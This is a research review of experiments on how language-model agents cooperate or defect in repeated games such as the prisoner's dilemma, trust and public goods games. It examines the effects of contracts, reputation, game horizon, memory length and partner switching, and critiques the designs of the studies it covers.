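With no mechanism, the population's score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. Defectors earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting its occasional cooperation, so GPT-4o died out and the other models lost the extra payoff it had been giving them. The remaining score comes entirely from the trust game. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Under these mechanisms, models that cooperate successfully with one another earn the most, and their advantage grows as they spread and meet one another more often. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second most successful model in the initial mixed population but the second least successful by the end, once the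 partners it had profited from were gone. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation because partners change constantly, leaving no fixed match-ups from which to calculate payoffs.

These results show which models' behaviour is rewarded under each set of rules. No model changed its behaviour during the simulation, and no agent with a new strategy could enter, such as one trained to look for weaknesses in contracts. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, so a population that started with fewer capable cooperators could settle there instead.

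### Results that theory does not predict

In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ and the history length. These are the scores for different values of δ, on the same scale as before:

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| **Reputation, simpler** | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, fuller** | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The score for repetition hardly changed with δ or history length. It was 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85 when agents saw two, three and four rounds. Tewolde and colleagues point to similar findings for δ in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), and for history length in older models in *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024).

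This is weaker evidence against incentive tracking than it looks. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.5 and risk-dominant once it reaches about 0.67, and all three tested values are above both thresholds. An agent that tracks incentives should still find cooperation somewhat more attractive as δ rises, because the confidence it needs that its partner will cooperate falls from 43% at the lowest value to 11% at the highest. But the models were already cooperating most of the time, so there was little room for an increase. A δ of 0.3, at which a selfish agent should defect, would have been a much better test.

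Tewolde and colleagues report that reputation worked better with lower δ and with shorter histories, although a lower chance of future rounds should make a good name less valuable. However, only the simpler version of reputation has a score that falls steadily as δ rises. In nearly all the other comparisons, the lowest score comes from the same batch of games, with a δ of 0.8 and three visible rounds, which suggests that chance plays some part. The scoring may also contribute. Each round's weight depends on δ, so the first round counts for about 30% of the score when δ is 0.7 but only about 10% when it is 0.9. If cooperation declines over a game, a lower δ will produce a higher score even when the agents behave the same way.

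There are signs of such a decline. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. None of the strategies in the proofs would lead to this. The agents did respond to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. The lower cooperation with partners who had just cooperated may be partly because partners have no history only in the first round, and by later rounds an agent may have become warier of everyone after other partners defected against it.

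### Why contracts did better than reputation

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the arrangements differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what the rules change and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and mediation reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, infer what the partner will do next and decide how to respond. The fuller version of reputation provides exactly the information that the standing rule needs, yet it scored lower, possibly because the extra detail was distracting. GPT-5.2 classified the agents' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of cases under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement.

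Legibility is a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by presenting the same incentives more and less clearly. A competent agent that doubted its partners might produce a similar ranking. Under a well-designed contract, cooperating is the best choice whatever others do, so the agent doesn't need to trust anyone. Under reputation, cooperating is worthwhile only if enough future partners will read the agent's record and reward cooperation, and some in this population would not. The prompts also differ. The contract prompt ends by urging the agent to "consider the contract when making your strategy decisions", while the repetition prompt only mentions that the agent's moves may influence others.

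The quality of the proposals also mattered. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' proposals met this standard only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because agents usually voted for it and then signed. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best action but still submitted a random mixture of actions to stay unpredictable.

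Contracts benefited some models more than others. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had kept their unit, while the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.64. Since full cooperation gives each player 1.5 points, the contracts must have transferred points from some models to others. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

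The ranking depends on how each arrangement is implemented. *GT-HarmBench* compared five interventions across 1,535 games and six models. A mediator increased socially desirable choices most, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contracts least, by 0.03. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board on which each needed the other's coloured chips. Contracts that the software enforced automatically raised joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Contracts left in ordinary language, with another model judging which moves they covered, could be worse than none. On boards where each player depended on the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with ordinary-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with automatic ones. Agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer of the extra trades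 they still needed, often giving the contract as their reason. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares one or two versions of each arrangement, and that reputation might do better if agents could first agree on how to interpret a record.

### Incentives or wording

The pattern is good evidence that these models respond to incentives. With the same models, payoffs and instructions, agents went from almost universal defection to recovering 80% of the gains from cooperation when they could sign contracts. A fixed disposition to cooperate or defect cannot explain that change. The justifications the judge model found most often were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium reasoning, but agents told to maximize points would probably give such reasons whatever produced their choices.

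Cue retrieval is harder to rule out, because each arrangement changes the prompt's text along with the incentives. A model might cooperate under repetition because it was trained on many texts that recommend cooperating in repeated games, which would also explain why changing δ made so little difference. Contracts are better evidence of calculation, because another model has just made up the payments and no textbook contains the answer. Because they repeated each match-up only three times, Tewolde and colleagues draw their conclusions from pooled results, so the evidence is stronger for the models as a group than for any one model.

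Kundu and colleagues did change behaviour in the same prisoner's dilemma by telling agents, as a percentage, how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Cooperating with a similar partner can be selfish, because if two agents nearly always choose alike, one that cooperates can expect the other to do the same. Some decision theorists accept this as a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't apply when the percentage comes from comparing random die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when that percentage was high, and Gemini sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

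## Experiments on how long the game lasts

CoopEval's three continuation probabilities were all high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so it did not test whether models defect when a game is likely to end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) included such a game in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, where they ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most tournaments, two models played each other and ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after the round, up to 20 rounds of history and an instruction to maximize its total score. The model wrote a short rationale and then its move.

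The game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so the chance of another round, δ, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. An agent that tracks incentives may therefore cooperate in the first two cases but should defect in the third. In that case, against an opponent playing grim trigger, cooperating earns 4 points on average and defecting at once earns about 5.3. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative. All four models are now old.

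| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 63 | 47 | not tested |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 81 | 80 | not tested |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85 | 77 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88 | 87 | 96 |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash did what the theory prescribes. Because Gemini started every match with no record of its opponent, its opening defections cannot have been retaliation. After each of a tournament's five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave high-scoring players more copies in the next phase and low-scoring players fewer. In the short games, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase.

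Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% as a shift towards pure cooperation, but much of the rise may have occurred without a change in strategy. When three-quarters of matches end after one round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player who opens by cooperating and retaliates later will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, because it has less time to retaliate. GPT-4o mini did retaliate in the longest games, where it cooperated after only about 16% of the rounds in which a partner had exploited it. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when the match would probably end after one round.

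Gemini's smaller fall, from 85% to 77%, is also hard to interpret. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99% of the time in the longer games and 98% in the shorter ones, so the fall must come from opening moves and rounds that followed a defection. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed along the way, though neither problem could explain a fall to 2%.

### What the models wrote about the horizon

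Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 rationales. When the game had a 75% chance of ending, Gemini referred to the horizon in 146 of the 148 rationales on which the two classifiers agreed. GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10, a sample too small to support much of a comparison.

Gemini made one of its rare cooperative moves in the short games after miscalculating how long the match would last. It calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33, and decided that building cooperation was worth the risk. Four rounds is the correct average for a 25% chance of ending, and cooperating would have been sensible in that game. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning determines the move. The move is some evidence for this, since it fits the mistaken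 figure and not the correct one. But Gemini also recommended tit-for-tat for its proven record in the same rationale, so it may have been recalling standard advice about repeated games rather than acting on its calculation.

Other rationales mention the horizon without using it sensibly. GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance that the match would end and then cooperated to build trust. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in a tournament where that chance was 10%, once called it high and gave it as a reason to defect. How often a model mentions the horizon is therefore a poor measure of whether the horizon affects its choices.

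### A known final round

In a known final round, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever it expects of its partner. Affonso had models play ten-round games in which the prompt announced the length and the number of the current round. These are the percentages of cooperative choices in three of the rounds, combining several versions of the prisoner's dilemma with public goods games and other social dilemmas:

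| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro played 61 of these games against fixed strategies, some of which were still cooperating at the end, and it defected in every final round. Only the approaching end can explain this. Its earlier cooperation was not a failure of backward induction, because cooperating until the last round is the best plan against grim trigger. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is correct only against a partner who will also defect.

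Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake even when it loses them points. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Opus 4.6 copied its partner's previous move and didn't treat the final round as special. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If those rates held in round ten, its final cooperation rate of 57% requires only that its partners cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds. That is plausible because many of the fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, keep cooperating with anyone who doesn't defect first.

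The same calculation does not explain Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate of 32% in the final round. For it to do so, Sonnet's partners would have to have cooperated in only about 29% of ninth rounds, but Sonnet faced the same kinds of opponent as Opus. It evidently cooperated less because the game was ending. It also defected almost every time in CoopEval's single-round games, where the prompt told it to maximize its points. If Sonnet 4.5 values cooperation for its own sake, that value is weak enough for an instruction to override.

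Some details make the final-round rates harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 played 72 games, usually one for each combination of game and opponent, so its 57% could easily be ten points too high or too low. The most profitable final move also differs between games. In one game, two players each take up to 50 units from a shared stock, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. A player who expects the other to take 40 does best by taking 30, so even a purely selfish player may show restraint in the last round.

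Affonso also acknowledges that these models may not apply backward induction to decisions about cooperating. The results do show that three of the four Claude models often passed up a last chance to exploit a cooperative partner. Either a fixed policy of reciprocity or concern for the partner's payoff would produce this behavior. Comparing final-round cooperation rates after the partner cooperated with those after it defected would help to distinguish reciprocity from unconditional kindness. Distinguishing a habit of reciprocity from real concern would require a game with no earlier moves to copy, in which the model knows that its partner will cooperate.

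### A long game or just the word for one

A model could also cooperate more simply because a prompt describes an open-ended relationship, without working out what the current round is worth. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found this pattern in Qwen 2.5, an older family of openly available models. Groups of four agents played a public goods game with 20 tokens each, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every player. One prompt announced ten rounds, while another said that the game had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

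Contributing can be an equilibrium in the open-ended version. A free-rider earns 44 instead of 32 in one round, then 20 in each later round if the others stop contributing in response. Contributing is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, and δ in this game is 0.8.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game than in the ten-round game. Smaller models and versions not trained to follow instructions did not respond to the difference between the games. Theory predicts higher contributions in the open-ended game, but that game lasts only five rounds on average, half as long as the other. An agent that based its contributions on the number of rounds left would have more reason to contribute at the start of the ten-round game. The large model's higher contributions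 in the open-ended game make sense only if it either reasoned backwards from the known end of the ten-round game or associated open-ended games with cooperation.

Teo tested for backward reasoning by adding a sentence that told agents they were in the final round. The large model contributed its usual amount at every setting but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. Models of all sizes also did not reduce their contributions as the end approached. On average, contributions rose by 0.1 to 0.2 tokens a round, while people in a comparable experiment reduced theirs by 0.9. The large model did respond to other information in the prompt, giving about half a token more for each extra token that the prompt said the others would contribute.

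Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation that suits the category of game and then sticks to it. The evidence that it retrieves such a level is good, apart from a possible problem with the final-round prompt. Teo's example prompt describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the last round. If the real prompts contained the same contradiction, the model might reasonably have discounted the announcement. The neutral prompt also sets no goal, so contributing in the last round is not the mistake it would be for an agent told to maximize its earnings.

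These results are compatible with Gemini 3 Pro defecting in every final round. As Teo points out, the models in Affonso's comparison are far more capable. Perhaps only stronger models can act on a final round, though Opus 4.6 shows that a strong model doesn't necessarily use this ability to exploit others.

### Changing how much the future counts

The most direct way to test the theory is to change only the value of future rounds. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a discount factor, the weight a player gives to a payoff one step later compared with the same payoff now. It plays the same role as δ in the calculations. A player with a discount factor of 0.1 values 10 points in the next round as much as 1 point now.

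Nine agents played a donation game in which giving cost 1 and benefited the recipient by 5. No two agents met twice, and each agent alternated between giving and receiving. After every decision, the recipient posted a message about the donor that everyone could read. Suppose that donors refuse anyone with a report of refusing, and write γ for the discount factor. A donor who always gives can then expect

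−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who always refuses gets 0, so giving is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is at least 0.2. The table shows how often agents gave when the prompt announced exactly 36 rounds, and when it described an endless game with γ below or above 0.2. The 36-round game used a γ of 0.99.

| | 36 rounds | Endless, γ = 0.1 | Endless, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
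| **DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 2% | 1% | 98% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 4% | 69% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 52% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning** | 0% | 27% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 54% | 24% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Six of the eight models almost never gave when told the game would last 36 rounds, but gave most of the time when told it was endless. Both versions actually lasted 36 rounds, so only the description differed. In a second game, where both partners chose at once, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models showed a similar pattern. They cooperated at most 5% of the time when the game had a known length, and between 49% and 100% of the time when it did not.

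However, the prompts gave the agents a lot of help. They described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. An optional passage also recommended backward induction for games of known length, advice that comes close to giving away the answer. The main runs seem to have included this passage, because the agents' published reflections use its vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues report that removing it mattered little for most models, but the results they describe are for endless games.

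The comparison between discount factors avoids this problem because the advice is the same in both endless games and only the value changes. Three models switched largely or almost completely from refusing to giving, which is strong evidence that they use the discount factor. But they may be following a rule of thumb, such as "be selfish when the future hardly counts", rather than calculating a threshold. Such a rule would produce the same switch between values as far apart as 0.1 and 0.99.

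One of DeepSeek's reflections suggests that it sometimes calculates. With a discount factor of 0.5, it put the value of cooperating at about 2 and the value of deviating at about −0.333. The first figure matches the formula above. The second is the exact value of refusing once and then giving again while nobody gives in return, since those later gifts reduce the total by 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. The model is unlikely to have recalled these figures from a text about reputation, because they depend on this game's payoffs and alternating roles.

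A stricter test would keep the discount factor at 0.5 and change the benefit of a gift. An agent should give when the benefit is 5 but refuse when it is 1.5, because the lower benefit raises the threshold discount factor to 0.67. An agent that relied on a rule of thumb about the future would behave the same way in both games. Dal Bó's experiment with students used the same logic.

GPT-4o mini barely responded to the horizon in any of these conditions, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. The two studies used different games and prompts, and both told the model to maximize its own payoff, so its tendency to cooperate even when the horizon is short looks like a disposition of the model. However, it gave only 36% of the time in the endless game when recipients could not post messages, so its cooperation is not unconditional.

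### The horizon that players know about

Zhu and colleagues' endless game could not have continued past round 36, because nine agents form only 36 different pairs and no pair met twice. Each agent made just four decisions as a donor. The rules in the prompt did not give the number of players, so an agent had no simple way to discover the limit on rounds. It should have acted on the endless future that the prompt described, so the theory of endless games is the right standard for its behavior.

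The same applies to CoopEval and to the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, where the real horizon also differed from the stated one. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, matches lasted at most thirty rounds, but fewer than 5% would have reached that limit even with the lowest chance of ending. If only the experimenter knows which round is last, the players' cooperation in that round is not evidence that they fail at backward induction.

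If the prompt doesn't state a horizon, the results can't be compared with theory. Teo included a third version of the public goods game that mentioned only "a series of rounds". Without a final round or a continuation probability, there is no δ to compare with the threshold, and either contributing or free-riding can be correct, depending on how long the agent guesses the game will last. Two models that behave differently in such a game may have different dispositions, or they may have made different guesses. An experimenter who calculates a threshold from a number the models weren't given would mistake those guesses for good or bad strategy.

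### Looking past the next move

To respond to a known horizon, an agent has to compare whole plans, including how its partner will react to each one. Suppose an agent instead considers only the current round, predicting its partner's next move and choosing the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any single move, so this agent will defect whether δ is 0.1 or 0.99.

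*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) makes this distinction mathematically. It proves that agents who only predict the next move and reply to it will, under certain conditions, settle near an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Agents who learn their partners' strategies and evaluate the rest of the game can settle near an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may involve cooperation. The proof requires only that these agents guess a partner's strategy with a probability proportional to how likely it seems, and that their replies become nearly optimal as evidence accumulates.

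Kang tested the prediction that planning ahead sustains cooperative outcomes that one-step reasoning does not. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, played each other in five repeated games. The model used its ordinary reasoning, a procedure that looks one move ahead, or a procedure that samples a guess about the partner's strategy and plans a reply to it. The simulations supported the prediction, but because Kang supplied the planning procedure, they don't show that a model will plan this way unprompted.

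A much lighter intervention may work for some models. In SODE, a one-sentence reminder about the total score made one reasoning model distinguish more sharply between generous and extortionate partners. A model that defects in a long game may therefore be able to account for future payoffs but not do so until the prompt directs it to.

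## Experiments on memory and on keeping the same partner

An agent has a reason to consider how its partner will react only if the partner will see what it did. If neither player can see past rounds, neither can reward cooperation or respond to defection, so a player who cares only about their own payoff should defect however long the game lasts. Seeing one past round is enough to change this, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger need only the previous round.

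A longer record can help when moves sometimes go wrong. Suppose a partner either means to cooperate every time or means to defect every time, and each move has a small probability ε of coming out as its opposite. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives how many defections an agent should overlook in this situation. Let h be the number of visible rounds and π the probability that the agent gave to a cooperative partner beforehand. After k defections, the agent should still consider the partner cooperative if

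k < ½ [h + ln(π/(1 − π)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)].

If π is 50%, the second term is zero, and the agent should overlook defections as long as they make up less than half of the record. An agent that sees ten rounds can overlook four defections, while an agent that sees only one round cannot overlook any. By this reasoning, more memory should make an agent more forgiving of an accidental defection.

But real partners react to each other, so one defection can lead to many more. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews simulations with contradictory results. Longer memory protects cooperation against defectors in some simulations but traps players in cycles of punishment in others. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people also cooperated less when their record of past rounds was very long.

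### Eighty rounds instead of two

CoopEval found almost no difference between two, three and four visible rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu et al.) tested a much wider range, from no history to 80 rounds, in the same four games. Seven openly available models played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, three times under each condition. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and included an instruction to maximize long-run payoff. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each move.

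Cooperation is easily worthwhile with a δ of 0.99. By the grim-trigger calculation, the threshold is 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the more tempted player in the trust game. A longer record doesn't change these figures. An agent that tracks incentives should therefore cooperate less only if the record makes it expect less of its partner. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the 28 combinations of model and game:

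| Visible rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, trust game** | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, trust game** | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game** | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
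| **Mistral-7B, trust game** | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "cursed", meaning that cooperation fell as the record grew. In 15 of these, it fell by more than 20 percentage points when the record grew from two visible rounds to eighty. The other three involve Mistral-7B, the smallest model, whose cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 points. In the remaining ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more at every record length of two rounds or more.

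The same model can fall into either group. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma but in only 7% of choices in the trust game with the longest record. Liu and colleagues attribute the stable combinations mainly to forward-looking reasoning. A simpler possibility is that two copies that both open with cooperation build up a record with no defections to retaliate against, so they would look immune even if they could not recover from one.

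The low cooperation rates with no history are not clear evidence that agents followed their incentives. No partner could actually respond to a defection, but agents read in the standard prompt that the other player would see their move in future rounds. An agent that believed this had as much reason to cooperate as one with a visible record.

### How one defection can last

In Liu and colleagues' explanation, one agent defects, perhaps by chance, and its partner retaliates. If agents see only the last two rounds, both moves soon drop out of the record and the agents can start afresh. If they see the last eighty, the moves stay in the record for eighty rounds, and each new retaliation adds another defection until the record contains little else.

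The written reasoning of Gemma-3-12B in the trust game fits this account. With two past rounds visible, the model switched to cooperation in round 3 to break up a run of defections. With eighty past rounds visible, its reasoning in round 256 cited its partner's continued defection as grounds for defecting too, for a steady 4 points.

That second decision is correct only if the agent is almost certain that its partner will defect forever. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, and an agent that cooperates alone gets nothing. If two agents are stuck in mutual defection, one of them could cooperate for two rounds to see whether the other follows. Against a permanent defector, it would end up with an average of 199 fewer points than if it kept defecting. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the agent would lose 100 points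 in the first round and gain 100 in every later one, for an average net gain of 9,800. Cooperating for two rounds is therefore worthwhile if there is even a 2% chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how a model gives up on such a partner. They interrupted a small reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked which strategy its partner was using. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability it gave to the right answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. In nearly 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one round, it settled on tit-for-tat, then reconsidered its own defection in round 3 and abandoned the correct answer.

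This model's record covered at most ten rounds. Once those rounds contain only mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as always defecting, so a longer record that still showed the opening rounds might have helped.

Experience with a partner can also reduce cooperation for a purely selfish reason. When the same model faced a partner that always cooperated, it became more confident that it had identified the partner's strategy, and its probability of defecting rose from 60% to 98%. This selfish motive is less likely to explain the decline in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the partners were copies of the same model and often retaliated.

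### Testing the explanation

If long prompts simply make models play worse, then changing what the record contains should make no difference. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by always showing 80 rounds but replacing the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. These are the cooperation rates, with the results for a plain two-round record alongside:

| | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented |
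|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 51.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 28.7 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50.8 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 45.0 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |

The length of the prompt isn't the cause. But all five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with two real rounds alone, so the invented record did more than hide old defections. The models could be continuing whatever pattern fills their prompt, which would be a form of cue retrieval, but a sensible agent would also cooperate more with a partner that has a long record of cooperation. The test shows that the content of the record matters, but not how the models use it.

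In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also invented histories that mixed rounds of full cooperation and full defection. With only two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3% after a mixed one. Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round after either history, which they count as resistance to bad memories. However, they based the mix on how agents had actually played, and Llama 3.3 had always cooperated in this game, so its "mixed" history may have contained no defections.

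Another test gave the two partners memories of different lengths. Both agents play the same game, so a difference in their choices should come from how many past rounds each can see. In the trust game, agents that saw 80 rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less than partners that saw two. But the two players in this game have different roles, and one is more tempted to defect. The results always list the agent with the short memory as player one, so some of the gap may come from the role unless the researchers also swapped the roles.

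The public goods game avoids this problem because its three players have identical roles. When one agent with a short memory played two with long memories, the short-memory agent contributed much more than the others in two of the five models: 38% against 5% for GPT-OSS-20B, and 71% against 49% for Mistral-7B. The gap was 5 points for Gemma and about 1 point or less for the two Llama models. So for some models, reading a long record makes an agent less cooperative, regardless of what its partners can see.

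Liu and colleagues also conclude that agents with long memories spread distrust through a group. Their results for Mistral-7B fit this, since cooperation fell each time they replaced a short memory with a long one. Their results for Llama 4 Scout don't, because cooperation rose from 83% when all three agents had short memories to 89% with one long memory and 90% with two, and fell to 46% only when all three had long memories.

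### What written reasoning adds

Liu and colleagues then told agents to output only a move. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7% to 100%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's in the traveler's dilemma rose from 8% to 85%. They conclude that written reasoning amplifies the curse because it lets an agent list past defections and justify retaliation.

Even with instructions to give only a move, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25% as its record grew from two rounds to eighty, and GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% to 2%. These are the games in which reasoning harmed each model's cooperation most. Both are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before answering despite the instruction.

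Some of the other models hardly responded to the record when they didn't write out their reasoning, so a bad record could do little to harm their play or help them learn. Gemma never contributed in the public goods game and nearly always named the highest price in the traveler's dilemma, except when it saw exactly three rounds. Several models' results change sharply at three rounds, often towards their results with reasoning, so those runs may have differed in some other way.

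A more serious problem with the comparison is that reasoning changed how the models played even with no history. In the prisoner's dilemma without any history, six of the seven models cooperated more than 90% of the time when they didn't reason, and none did when they reasoned. Reasoning may therefore have led models to defect first, rather than to respond worse to later defections. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to give the models the same record of play with and without reasoning.

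Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how likely their model was to choose the best move before and after it reasoned about the same history. Against tit-for-tat, the probability fell from 71% to 35%. It rose against the other four opponents, but for three of them the best move was always to defect. In this model, reasoning mostly increases defection, which is a mistake only when the partner would reciprocate cooperation.

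### Remembering many partners

Hishiki and colleagues found a similar decline with much shorter records and a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A hundred agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection −1, so moving away was better than staying to defect. Each agent could see its neighbours' current choices, along with its last zero to three encounters with each of them. These are the proportions who cooperated:

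| Remembered encounters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No assigned personality** | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| **Assigned personalities** | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Unlike most of Liu and colleagues' agents, these agents cooperated most when they had no memory. They may not have needed it, because they could see their neighbours' current choices and so join cooperators and leave defectors.

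The software also reversed 3% of choices at random, so some defections were accidental. The assigned personalities varied in traits such as agreeableness, so some agents were more inclined to defect. A longer memory harmed cooperation most in this mixed population, as expected if memory prolongs defection once an agent has started it.

Agents with longer memories wrote about the past in increasingly negative terms, even in the first 30 of 500 steps. Hishiki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model inherently tends to read memories negatively. But a random half of the agents began by defecting, so even early memories contained many real defections, and an accurate reading of them would also have been negative.

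### The same partner or a new one

People cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. The models also played 100 rounds, with the same payoffs. Their prompt labeled the two moves blue and yellow and never named the game.

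None of the five models reproduced the human drop in cooperation with changing partners. Microsoft's Phi and Llama 3.1 instead cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi rising from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. The other three were highly cooperative in both versions. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round, Falcon stayed above 87%, and Gemma fell slightly, from 93% to 88%, when partners changed.

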